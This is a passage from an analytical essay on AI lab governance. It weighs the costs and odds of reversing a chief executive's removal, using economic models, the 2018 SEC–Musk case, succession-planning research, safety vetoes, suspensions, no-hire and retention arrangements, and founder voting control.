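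The entrepreneur's bargaining power depends on what the assets could earn under someone else. If the equipment in the example could earn 7 without the entrepreneur, the investor would refuse to accept less than 7, and the entrepreneur could get no more than 3. An AI lab keeps its trained models, code and customer contracts when its leader leaves, so its board is in a stronger position than the investor in the original example. However, Hart and Moore assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the assets, whereas Altman had an offer from Microsoft two days after his dismissal.

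### Boards may overestimate the cost

Directors may also be more reluctant to dismiss leaders than the real cost justifies. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) modeled directors who gradually learn how able their chief executive is and decide whether to hire a replacement. Boards fire chief executives so rarely that the model matches the real rate only if the average board behaves as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor concludes that this figure mainly reflects chief executives' entrenchment, not a real loss to shareholders.

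Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports higher figures from the research. Boards behaved as if firing a chief executive cost about $1.3 billion, but the real cost, including severance pay, search fees and disruption, was about $300 million. The other $1 billion represents directors' own reasons for avoiding a dismissal, such as stress, the loss of a friend or ally, or a lack of concern for shareholders. The model predicts that without these reasons, large American companies would fire 13% of their chief executives each year instead of 2%, and would be worth 3% more.

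In *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, Nickerson (2013) used another model to estimate that the cost of switching chief executives lowers the median company's value by 4.8%. Much of this is the hidden cost of companies being unable to hire the managers who would suit them best.

These results suggest that an ordinary board should be more willing to dismiss its leader, but they are weaker evidence about AI labs. In the larger half of the companies Taylor studied, the entrenchment cost was close to zero. Taylor suggests that directors of large companies may be more willing to act because they are more prominent and care more about their reputations. The leading labs' directors are at least as prominent. Taylor also infers directors' reluctance from dismissals that never happened, so some of what the study counts as entrenchment may be sensible reasons for keeping a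 leader.

The real cost could be much higher at an AI lab, too. Knowledge at Wharton cites research showing that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another company, it is 90% smaller than the one they left. Few of them can then do their old employer much damage. But a famous AI researcher or founder can raise billions of dollars for a new lab and hire former colleagues. $300 million is 0.03% of the value of a $1 trillion company, so severance and search fees would hardly matter. Almost all of C would come from losing the leader and the people and money that might follow.

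Taylor also warns that some protection from dismissal may be good for shareholders, because fewer talented people would want the job if boards fired leaders more readily. The threat of dismissal could also deter cautious leaders, whom a board might fire for being too slow.

### Who pays and who benefits

Hamdani and Kastiel describe the shareholders' calculation. If shareholders believe a chief executive is responsible for 5% of the company's value, they will keep that person until the executive's misconduct is likely to cost the company more than 5%. This is the same inequality, except that it assumes no chance of reversal and leaves out harm to outsiders.

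Leaving out that harm can change whether a removal seems worthwhile. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so if a company worth $1 trillion causes a $10 trillion catastrophe, they bear at most a tenth of the harm as shareholders. Suppose a new leader would reduce the probability of the catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The total expected gain is $500 billion, but the shareholders' part is at most $50 billion. They would oppose a removal that cost them $60 billion, even if it were certain to last and the public gained $450 billion.

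A loss too large for shareholders may therefore still be worth bearing. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take this into account, and OpenAI's directors must put its mission first on safety questions. The law gives directors of ordinary companies less encouragement. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, Delaware courts can hold directors liable for failing to monitor serious wrongdoing. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that without this threat, boards might choose to remain ignorant of a star's misconduct to avoid confronting them. But the doctrine is mainly useful when a company breaks the law, and a reckless decision about an AI model may be legal.

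The fall in a lab's value is also larger than the cost to society, because some of the lost business goes to competitors. AMD's shares, for example, rose on the day Huang resigned from Nvidia. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies would recover part of the loss, but an employee with most of their savings in one lab would not.

A removal can be good for society as a whole and still fail, because the people who lose from it are usually the ones who can reverse it. Investors can withhold money and staff can resign, as they threatened to at OpenAI, while the public has no vote and may never learn what danger it has avoided. The more one-sided the division of losses and benefits, the higher r is likely to be.

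### The SEC and Elon Musk in 2018

An outside regulator can face the same choice as a board. On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk, then Tesla's chairman and chief executive, tweeted that he could take the company private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The SEC, the US markets regulator, concluded that he had not agreed terms with anyone.

The SEC first offered to settle. Laursen (2018), in *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe*, reports that Musk told Tesla's board he would step down if it accepted. This is the threat that Hart and Moore describe. The directors gave in and publicly declared their full confidence in him.

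The SEC sued Elon Musk on 27 September 2018 and asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company, which would have forced him out of Tesla's management (SEC, 2018). Tesla's shares fell nearly 14% the next day, from $307.52 to $264.77, apparently because investors feared that he would have to leave, according to *Tesla Stock Is Crashing After SEC Fraud Lawsuit Against Elon Musk* (Vanian, 2018).

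The two sides settled that Saturday. Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive. He and Tesla each paid a $20 million penalty, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and oversee his communications with investors. Bloomberg's *Tesla Shares Jump After SEC Settlement Leaves Musk as CEO* reported that the shares rose by as much as 17% on Monday, to $309.99. This more than reversed Friday's fall.

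If investors thought there was an even chance that Musk would have to leave, a 14% fall would imply that Tesla was worth about 28% less without him. This estimate is rough because nobody knows what odds investors assumed, and they may also have been worried about the lawsuit itself.

When it announced the settlement, the SEC said the aim was to "prevent further market disruption and harm to Tesla's shareholders". Clayton (2018), the SEC's chairman, wrote in *Statement Regarding Agreed Settlements with Elon Musk and Tesla* that the interests of ordinary shareholders are often tied to those of the officials who have done wrong, and that the "skills and support of certain individuals" may be important to a company's future. He was describing enforcement in general, though the statement was about Musk. Hamdani and Kastiel say that Tesla's dependence on Musk "perhaps explains" why the SEC let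 him stay.

The share price may not have forced the SEC to retreat. The SEC had probably been willing to let Musk stay as chief executive all along, and may have asked for the ban partly to put pressure on him. The offer he rejected before the suit seems to have let him keep that job too. The final terms were harsher than that offer, since they kept him out of the chairmanship for an extra year and doubled his fine.

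The SEC's job is to protect investors, and removing Musk would have hurt many of them. A regulator responsible for AI safety would have less reason to spare a lab's shareholders, because its main job would be to protect other people. But it would still come under pressure from investors and from any part of the government that relied on the lab.

### Could removal make AI less safe?

If a lab is more careful than its competitors, weakening it may increase the overall danger. Customers and researchers who leave will mostly go to other labs. This limits the economic cost of a removal, but it could also reduce the gain in safety.

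Suppose a new leader would cut the chance that the lab causes a catastrophe from 3% to 1%, but the change would also let competitors grow faster, raising the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe from 5% to 6%. The net reduction in risk would be about 1 percentage point instead of 2, which halves B. If the competitors' risk rose to 8%, the removal would do more harm than good.

The argument has some force at a lab with good safety procedures and a somewhat careless leader. It is weaker when the leader is the main reason for the danger, because the lab may then be no more careful than its competitors. Almost any lab could also use the argument to excuse almost anything, since most leaders believe their own lab is among the more responsible ones. Directors who hear it should ask which competitor would gain, by how much, and why that competitor is more dangerous.

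Directors may also be wrong about the leader. Suppose replacing the leader would be worth $500 billion if they are right, but would do $500 billion of harm if they are wrong and the successor is more dangerous. If they are 60% sure they are right, the expected gain is 0.6 × $500 billion − 0.4 × $500 billion, or $100 billion. That would justify a removal that cost $60 billion, provided the chance of reversal was below 40%, but not one that cost $300 billion.

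According to Taylor, profits are a poor guide to a chief executive's ability, so boards also look at things like market share and new projects. A safety record is an even poorer guide, because a lab that has never caused a catastrophe may have been careful or lucky. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on unchecked evidence from one executive.

But directors can also underestimate the danger of keeping a leader. Much of what they know about a model's dangers comes from the leader they are judging, and directors have personal reasons to believe good news. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when a mistake would be easy to correct, but when the risk is a catastrophe, it could mean waiting until the harm has been done. An independent investigation that takes a few weeks would often be worthwhile, particularly if the board can halt a dangerous release in the meantime.

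### If AI does more of the research

OpenAI's staff could threaten the board because the company needed them. As AI takes over more of a lab's research, that threat should become weaker. In Hart and Moore's terms, the assets that stay behind will be able to earn more without the people who leave. Suppose a lab's models and computers could produce only 30% of its output without its present staff. A mass resignation would then cut output by 70%. If automation raised the 30% to 80%, the same resignation would cut output by only 20%.

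This would help a board that wanted to remove a leader. C would be lower because fewer of the lab's capabilities could leave with the leader. Reversal would also be less likely because the staff would have less bargaining power. A successor might be able to keep the lab running with a few dozen people who understood its systems.

The same change would also make the leader less dependent on the staff. Researchers can check a reckless chief executive by refusing to work on a dangerous project or threatening to resign over it, and that check would weaken. A smaller staff would mean fewer people who might notice a problem and tell the directors. At Anthropic, the founders would need employees' votes to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a small staff that management had chosen carefully might be easier to win over.

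In between, dependence could become more concentrated if AI does most of the routine research but a handful of people still decide what to investigate and check the results. Losing those few could do more damage than losing hundreds of researchers does now, so a leader who was close to them would be harder to remove than before.

Even with automation, a board would still face other kinds of pressure. Nvidia's directors, for example, took Huang back without a reported threat of mass resignation. A dismissed leader might also find it easier to start a competitor if a small team with enough computing power could do the work of a large lab. However, the leader would still have to raise the money and would have no right to take the old lab's models.

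If automated systems did more of a lab's research, control of its computers would matter more on the day of a dismissal. Human researchers can decide whether the board or the former chief executive is in charge, but automated systems may carry out instructions from any account with permission to give them. After voting to dismiss the leader, the board would need someone it trusted who knew how to cancel the leader's access at once.

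## What succession planning can and cannot do

A board can make a leader easier to remove by preparing a successor long before any dispute. If investors and staff already trust the successor, losing the leader does less damage. The handover takes less time, and employees have someone else to follow, so they are less likely to force the old leader's return. Directors who have no thought of removing anyone need the same preparations in case the leader falls ill, and those preparations still make removal easier.

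The table gives invented figures for a lab worth $1 trillion. As before, the safety gain needed is the cost divided by the chance that the removal lasts.

| | No prepared successor | Prepared deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Successor is less able than the leader | $80 billion | $50 billion |
| Disruption during the handover | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Total cost | $110 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of reversal | 50% | 30% |
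| Safety gain needed | $220 billion | $100 billion |

The lower cost alone would reduce the gain needed to $140 billion. The rest of the improvement comes from the smaller chance of reversal.

### What a working plan contains

The most urgent part of a plan is an emergency successor, a person named in advance to take over immediately if the chief executive leaves without warning. That person has to agree beforehand to serve after a dismissal as well as after an illness. OpenAI's directors told Mira Murati of her appointment the night before they dismissed Sam Altman, and within days she was working to bring him back.

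The board also needs a longer list of candidates for the permanent job, since someone who can keep a company stable for a month may not be the best person to run it for ten years. Some investors press companies to prepare for both situations. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) describes one North American labour union's pension fund that asks for an emergency procedure and a separate plan that begins three years before an expected handover. The fund also wants directors to review the plans every year and assess candidates against clear criteria.

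Deputies need their own relationships with major investors and government officials. If only the chief executive knows these people, a successor has to win their trust during a crisis.

Some of what the leader knows and controls has to be written down: who can approve a model's release, who can allocate or cut off computing power, and what the leader has promised to customers and research teams. Handing over to a new leader may become harder as AI does more of the work. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. A new leader may find fewer people who know from experience how the systems work.

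Finally, the directors should regularly discuss the plan without the chief executive and get to know the candidates directly. Otherwise they will learn about possible replacements mostly from the chief executive.

### Do companies with plans do better?

Cvijanović and colleagues studied 3,280 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1994 and 2010. Only 12.9% followed a plan that the company had disclosed at least a year earlier. They matched these cases with changes in the same industry and year at companies that had no plan but had similarly powerful chief executives and similarly independent boards.

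Companies appointed an interim chief executive in 20% of all cases, and those with succession plans were about 7 percentage points less likely to do so. Their share prices were steadier during the successor's first year. Their successors stayed longer, particularly after a forced exit, which is encouraging for a board considering a dismissal.

Forced exits were 6.6 percentage points less common at companies with plans. Cvijanović and colleagues still think planning makes boards readier to dismiss leaders who perform badly. When a new rule made American companies publish clearer performance measures from the end of 2006, dismissals became more closely tied to performance at companies without plans. At companies with plans, they were already closely tied to performance, and the rule made no clear difference. Forced exits may be rarer at companies with plans because their boards choose better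 leaders or arrange departures earlier.

The study probably makes plans look more effective than they are. It counted a change as planned only if the company mentioned its plan when describing the change. A company that abandoned its plan in a crisis would therefore count as having no plan.

The economists Francesco Celentano and Antonio Mello estimate in *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that using a succession plan cuts the losses from a change of chief executive by about a third and makes the board's assessment of internal candidates 25% more accurate. But in their model, a company avoids disruption only by promoting an insider. If it hires from outside, it bears the full losses from the change.

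Share prices show less benefit. Cvijanović and colleagues found that investors reacted no differently to a change of chief executive whether or not the company had a succession plan. They suggest that disclosing the plan had already raised the share price. Jenter and colleagues also found that the speed and type of succession explained little of the price reaction to chief executives' sudden deaths, so a plan probably helps more by producing a better successor than a faster one.

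### How much speed matters

The research on speed is contradictory. *The Roles Boards Play in CEO Succession Planning* (Rivolta, 2014) examined 919 changes of chief executive between 1999 and 2008 and measured how far in advance each departure was announced. Companies with less warning had worse share returns and cut investment more. Rivolta estimated that a lack of planning costs a company about $136 million when its chief executive leaves unexpectedly. But the study compared planned retirements with exits caused mainly by death and illness, and these differ in more than the amount of planning. For example, a leader who retires can still advise the successor.

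*Many Companies Aren't Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* (Murray, 2022) describes research from Stanford and Yale in which companies with interim leaders performed worse and were more likely to fail in the long run. Companies that took longer to find a permanent successor had worse results. But boards that appoint an interim leader have usually just fired someone, so many of these companies were probably in trouble already.

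Other studies found that waiting can help. *Worth the wait?* (Rivolta, 2018) found that delay after an unplanned departure was associated with stronger performance on average, presumably because some boards used the time to find a better candidate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Lame Duck CEOs* (2018) reports that companies with drawn-out successions earned 15% higher abnormal returns over the next three years than those with quick ones.

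An AI lab should be cautious about relying on these results. Rivolta found worse performance at companies with volatile share prices and at companies that had lost their chief executive to another company, and both conditions could easily apply to a lab. The companies in *Lame Duck CEOs* kept their old leader in office during the search, which a board can hardly do if it thinks that leader is reckless. An emergency successor with full authority could give a lab some of the benefit of a long search without leaving it leaderless.

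The make-up of the board affects how well a company copes when it has no succession plan. In Rivolta's 2014 research, the companies that recovered best from sudden departures had at least one other executive and well-connected outside directors on the board. The executive knew the business, and the outsiders could find candidates. *The Importance of Board Quality in the Event of a CEO Death* (Borokhovich, Brunarski and colleagues, 2006) found that share prices reacted better to executives' deaths when boards were more independent, especially when there was no obvious successor and the company was performing poorly.

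### Following a founder

*The Jensen Huang problem* (Wahba, 2026) reports that successors to founders are more likely than other new chief executives to leave early. One reason is that founders often stay involved. A 2024 analysis by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart found that 45% of founders remained as chair after stepping down as chief executive, compared with 33% of other chief executives. The founders had led their companies for 21 years on average, so many employees would never have worked under anyone else.

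Kevin Plank, founder of the sportswear company Under Armour, stepped down as chief executive in 2019 but stayed on as chief brand officer. Three other people held the job before he took it back in 2024. Leaving completely does not always help either. Chip Wilson, founder of the clothing company Lululemon, has publicly criticised four of his five successors.

Some of these early exits may have little to do with the founder. A founder may leave when growth is slowing, and the successor then takes the blame for a decline that had already begun. Successors can also do well. Brian Niccol took over the restaurant chain Chipotle from its founder in 2018 and helped it recover from a food safety crisis.

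Most of the founders in Wahba's examples left on reasonably good terms. A founder whom the board has fired for recklessness has much more reason to undermine the successor, and may still have allies throughout the company. At Nvidia, Jensen Huang's son, daughter and son-in-law still worked there after he resigned, and the son-in-law was a vice president responsible for expanding its AI infrastructure. A plan for replacing a founder therefore has to cover the successor's first year or two as well as the first day, including what role the founder will have, if any.

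### Why leaders and directors avoid planning

Chief executives have a reason to resist succession planning, because a ready successor makes them easier to dismiss. Consistent with this, Cvijanović and colleagues found that companies were less likely to have a plan when the chief executive had served for a long time or owned more of the company. Feelings matter too. In *Why Some CEOs Sabotage Planning for Their Successors*, Butcher reports the management scholar Donald Hambrick's point that chief executives differ in how willing they are to think about the end of their careers.

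Leaders can also give a respectable business reason for not preparing a successor. A deputy who could run the lab could also run a competitor, as Murati later did, and may leave if the top job does not become free. Naming one deputy as the heir may also prompt the others to leave. A board can reduce this risk by keeping its ranking of candidates confidential, but then staff and investors have less chance to get used to the likely successor.

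Directors also avoid the subject, because planning takes a lot of their time and the chief executive may see it as a sign of mistrust. Celentano and Mello found that companies' performance did not drop significantly when they adopted plans, so the plans seem to cost companies little. Yet boards behaved as if adopting one would cost 4% of the company's assets. Celentano and Mello attribute this to the personal burden on directors, and estimate that requiring every company to have a plan would raise shareholder value by 3.1%.

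Adding independent directors may not improve succession planning. Cvijanović and colleagues found that companies with more independent boards were more likely to have a plan, but Celentano and Mello found that having many independent directors did not seem to improve planning.

In a 2010 survey that Murray cites, only half of directors said they were ready to name a permanent successor if they had to, and 39% had no internal candidates. Boards have since improved, at least in documenting their plans. By 2019, about 70% of the companies in another survey had written succession plans.

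### What the labs disclose

The leading labs have published very little about who would replace their leaders. Anthropic tells investors that Dario Amodei's reputation is a risk to the business, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have publicly named an emergency successor. The lack of a public name is weak evidence that they have no successor in mind, because even the companies that disclosed plans in Cvijanović and colleagues' study never named candidates.

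Stock exchange rules will not necessarily produce more detail about succession plans. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to address succession in their governance guidelines, including what they would do in an emergency. Anthropic and Nvidia are listed on Nasdaq, so this rule does not apply to them.

On paper, Anthropic's most obvious emergency successor is Daniela Amodei, who is already president and chairs the board. She could probably reassure staff and customers if her brother fell ill. But directors who had dismissed him for recklessness might doubt that she would change course, and she might refuse to replace him.

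OpenAI has a similar problem. Greg Brockman, its president, has been running daily operations in 2026 after several other senior people left, which should make a temporary absence by Altman easier to manage. But Brockman resigned when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Because he is that loyal, he is a good emergency successor if Altman falls ill but probably a poor one if the board dismisses Altman again.

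Nvidia could name Colette Kress as interim chief executive on the day Huang resigned, but it had apparently not chosen a permanent successor after his 33 years in charge. The board told investors that it would consider internal and external candidates. Because the permanent job was still open, people who wanted Huang back did not have to argue against a particular replacement.

### When the successor agrees with the leader

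The biggest weakness of succession planning as a safety measure is that the least disruptive successor, an insider, may change nothing, because they may have helped make the decisions that worry the board.

In the invented example at the start of this section, a prepared deputy reduced the safety gain needed from $220 billion to $100 billion. Suppose an outsider would run the lab much more cautiously, for a gain of $250 billion, while the deputy would change little, for a gain of $80 billion. Removing the leader would then be worthwhile if the outsider took over but not if the deputy did, even though the outsider would be more expensive.

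Directors can partly avoid this by choosing the candidates themselves and asking them about specific decisions, such as which past releases they would have delayed. At least one candidate should have a record of disagreeing with the chief executive about safety. Such people are hard to keep, though. OpenAI lost both Jan Leike and the founders of Anthropic.

A plan also cannot stop staff from resigning together, investors from withholding money, or the emergency successor from backing out. A board could ask senior staff in advance whether they would work for a particular deputy, but asking could alert the leader, and staff might change their minds once the former leader was recruiting.

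Some companies buy key-person insurance, which pays the company if a named executive dies or becomes unable to work. It can keep a small startup going while the board looks for a replacement, but it does not normally cover a dismissal, so it would not help a board remove anyone. The payout would also be small for a leading lab. A $1 billion payout would cover less than 2% of a $60 billion loss, and Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz.

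## Governance designs that would make removal usable

Even a board with a successor ready may find dismissal too expensive, struggle to prove its case, or lose to people who can reinstate the leader. Rules agreed in advance can ease these problems and also let directors take away the particular power that worries them without dismissing the leader.

### Taking away a decision instead of the job

A board can move one kind of decision, such as whether to release a model or continue a training run, to a body that the chief executive cannot overrule. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has this power over releases. Investors and staff have much less reason to revolt when the leader stays, so this change costs less than dismissal and is more likely to last. The table compares the two options, using invented figures for a lab worth $1 trillion.

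| | Dismissal | Safety veto |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain if it lasts | $250 billion | $150 billion |
| Chance of reversal | 50% | 10% |
| Cost of trying | $60 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected gain minus cost | $65 billion | $120 billion |

The veto is the better choice here, even though a lasting dismissal would make the lab safer. But dismissal would again be better if the leader found ways around the veto that cut its safety gain below about $89 billion. A committee that can only halt releases cannot stop a leader from training a riskier model or using it inside the company. The committee also needs its own experts with direct access to the models, because otherwise the leader's staff will supply all its evidence.

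A veto can also drive away the people whose work it stops. Fried and Reiter (2026) suggest in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors may hesitate to hold back a project if its engineers could take it to another company. They also expect labs without such controls to take the opportunities that a more careful lab gives up.

Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company, tried a similar division of power. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever kept control of operations and finance but agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee.

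Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

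Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people appointed to guard a mission will both harm investors and defeat the mission. They think OpenAI's directors did both in 2023. Two cases are a small sample, and a dispute over where to sell ice cream is a poor guide to how investors would react to evidence of a dangerous model. But the Ben & Jerry's directors lost partly because Unilever controlled the business and could replace the person running it. A safety committee has the same weakness if the board will not dismiss a chief executive who evades the committee's orders.

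### A separate chair or a suspension

Separating the jobs of chair and chief executive is a milder step. The chair normally calls board meetings and sets the agenda, so an independent chair can have directors discuss the leader without the leader's permission. In October 2019, after two 737 Max crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing's board took the chairmanship away from its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and gave it to a non-executive director, David Calhoun. The board forced Muilenburg out in December, and Calhoun succeeded him.

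Separating the roles of chair and chief executive achieves little if the chair is an ally of the chief executive. Greg Brockman, not Sam Altman, chaired OpenAI's board in November 2023, and Dario Amodei's sister chairs Anthropic's. Elon Musk kept running Tesla after the SEC made him give up its chairmanship in 2018.

Directors who are unsure about a leader can suspend them while outsiders investigate. In the earlier example, directors are 60% sure that their leader is dangerous, and there is $500 billion to gain or lose. Dismissing the leader immediately, at a cost of $60 billion, has an expected net gain of $40 billion if the dismissal lasts.

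Now suppose an inquiry reaches the right answer 80% of the time. There is a 48% chance that it correctly finds the leader dangerous and an 8% chance that it wrongly does so. If the board dismisses the leader only after such a finding, the expected net gain is:

0.48 × $500 billion − 0.08 × $500 billion − 0.56 × $60 billion ≈ $166 billion

Waiting for the inquiry is therefore worthwhile even if it causes up to $126 billion in disruption, as long as the suspension also removes the danger in the meantime.

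A suspension gives both the leader's supporters and opponents time to organise. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of the taxi app Uber, began a leave of absence in June 2017 as the company dealt with an investigation into its workplace culture. He resigned about a week later, after major investors demanded it. Altman's supporters needed only a few days to organise for his return. A suspension therefore needs an end date and an acting chief executive with full authority. The board also has to cut off the leader's access to the lab's systems and decide whether the leader may contact staff and investors.

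### Rules for making the decision

A board can agree in advance on events that will start a formal review of its leader, such as giving directors false information about a safety test or releasing a model without the required approval. Directors then have to prove only that the event happened, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is likely. Under such a rule, Altman's alleged misstatement about which additions to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved could have led to a review by itself. These events should lead to a review rather than automatic dismissal, because otherwise a lab could lose a good leader over a minor breach.

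Competition may lead a lab to weaken rules like these. Fried and Reiter cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on potentially dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The triggers offer little protection if management can change them in the same way. Any change could require approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, and at OpenAI from the foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board.

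The board should also choose its investigators before it needs them. WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal only after he had returned. A firm that does no other work for the lab could agree in advance to start within days, finish by a fixed date and send its findings to every director except the leader. Its independence would still depend on who chose it, so the leader should have no part in choosing it.

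A duty to give reasons would make directors write down their case before they vote. When OpenAI's directors removed Altman, they gave staff almost no reasons to weigh against the claim that the company would collapse without him. Some evidence may be confidential, and a careless accusation could lead to a defamation suit, but directors can publish a summary and show the full evidence to a few trusted representatives of staff and investors. The duty also protects leaders, since directors may find that a case that persuaded them in private seems weak once they write it down.

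Those who hold the power to remove a leader also need advice from people who do not work for that leader. Morley and colleagues write that under the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, the trustees could ask the company for information and resources, but the company could refuse requests that were clearly unreasonable in cost or effort. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic also pays the trust a modest amount for its expenses. A fixed budget that the company could not cut would let the trustees hire their own lawyers and technical staff without telling the company why.

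These safeguards slow decisions. Jesse Fried, the law professor who wrote the paper with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Delay matters less for removing a chief executive, which a board should rarely do, than for routine product decisions.

Voting rules can also limit a board's power to remove a chief executive. Before Anthropic's listing, its charter allowed an agreement with investors to name matters that needed approval from either at least 61% of the directors or one director elected by investors, according to Fried and Reiter. The trust's four directors are only 57% of a seven-member board, so they could not meet the 61% threshold alone. The list of matters was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether it included dismissing the chief executive. A lab that wants its board to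 have that power should exempt dismissal from any such rule and say so publicly.

### Can partners promise not to hire the team?

Microsoft's job offers gave OpenAI's staff a place to move as a group. A board might therefore ask its investors and cloud suppliers to promise not to hire a dismissed leader's team for a period such as six months.

California law makes it hard for a lab to enforce its own employees' promises not to follow a leader to a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from working in a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has treated these contracts as void even if the employee signed them outside California.

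No-hire agreements between two companies are slightly more likely to be enforced. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that courts should judge restraints on dealings between businesses by their effect on competition, but the case did not concern hiring. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a state appeals court refused to enforce a broad clause that barred a client from hiring a consulting firm's employees.

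Antitrust law is another obstacle to promises not to recruit a lab's staff. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle engineers' claims that the companies had conspired not to recruit from one another. A court might accept a short restriction that a genuine partnership needed, for example to protect a joint project, but it would probably be less sympathetic to one meant to stop unhappy employees from leaving. Such a promise could also make it harder for safety researchers to leave a lab whose leader they considered reckless.

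It would be better for investors and suppliers to promise to keep providing money and computing power for a fixed period after a change of leader. This would restrict nobody's choice of job, and it would weaken the argument that the lab must take its old leader back to survive. Some investment funds have key-person clauses, which let investors stop contributing if a named manager leaves. A lab's board should refuse to give its own investors and suppliers a similar right. Investors may demand a better price in return for the promise, and a promise to continue existing contracts does not oblige anyone to join the next funding round.

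Investors can also have formal ways to punish a board. At OpenAI, according to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares that the foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a twelve-month period. The foundation would presumably choose the replacements, so investors could not use this power alone to bring a leader back. But directors considering whether to dismiss a leader would know that some of them might lose their seats for it.

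### Staff who can afford to stay

In 2023, OpenAI employees had a financial reason to want Altman back because the buyers in a pending share sale could still withdraw. A lab could require buyers to complete a sale at the agreed price even if the chief executive leaves after they sign. Buyers would want compensation for that risk, but the cost would be small compared with that of a mass resignation. Employees of a listed lab can instead sell their shares on the market once any ban on early sales has ended, but only at the market price after news of the departure.

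Retention bonuses could also help. If a lab worth $1 trillion promised 1,000 important employees $10 million each for staying a year after a change of leader, the total would be $10 billion, a sixth of the $60 billion loss in the earlier examples. The board should announce the scheme long before any dispute, since a sudden offer would look like a bribe and might reveal its plans. Cash is better than shares because the shares may lose value when the leader goes.

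Formal ways for staff to be heard might make a revolt less likely. At OpenAI, employees could see who had signed the letter, which put pressure on those who had not. A secret ballot would remove that pressure and could let staff say whether they would accept a particular successor, a choice the letter did not offer. Labs could also let employees elect directors, as Danish law does. Fried and Reiter note that employees at Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a foundation, can elect half as many directors as shareholders do.

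Staff representatives could warn a board of dangers that the chief executive had hidden, but they might also defend a popular leader. Employees who own valuable shares may care more about profit than the mission. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that makes this argument and calls such employees "superstakeholders". It is therefore safer to let staff advise the board and report problems to it confidentially than to give them a veto over the chief executive's dismissal.

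### Founder control as a shield

Founders increasingly keep control when their companies go public. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

Anthropic defends its founders' special vote as protection for its mission. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, quotes a draft prospectus that calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

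This defence has some force. Anthropic's founders could sell most of their shares without losing control, so investors who wanted riskier releases could not vote them out. Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, think that investors' power to end the trust keeps the trustees from going too far, but also makes them more likely to do too little to protect the public. The founders' votes help protect the public if the founders are more cautious than the investors.

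However, the votes would make founders who are wrong about a model's dangers, or who have come to care more about winning, as hard to remove as responsible ones. Fried and Reiter also doubt that most investors would strongly oppose the trust's directors if humanity really were at risk, and think those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism. If so, the votes are least necessary in the most dangerous cases.

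A lab could let founders use their votes to block a hostile takeover or a change to the company's public purpose, but not to elect directors or reverse a dismissal. Independent directors could then replace a founder while the mission kept most of its protection from investors. Founders would probably resist, because they value these votes largely for the control they give over who sits on the board.

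### Sharing control and ending it

Sharing the votes among several founders is better than giving them all to one person. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares Anthropic's plan with that of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders also hold special votes together. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to form a majority, whereas Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes alone. But founders who are friends and have worked together for years may still agree on almost everything, and two of Anthropic's seven are siblings. Sharing helps most when some founders have left the company, hold different views about risk and would not lose money or status by opposing the chief executive.

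Time limits on unequal voting rights address the possibility that founders will change. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds and other investors, wants these rights to end within seven years of a listing unless shareholders renew them. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that companies with permanent founder control had lower valuations seven or more years after listing than companies with time limits. The limits may not have caused the difference, since companies that accept them may have been better run anyway.

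Founder control can coincide with high share returns over a shorter period. Ritter found that shares in technology companies listed since 1980 with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control improves performance, because the most promising companies can most easily get investors to accept unequal votes. Share returns also exclude most of the harm that a dangerous model could do to outsiders.

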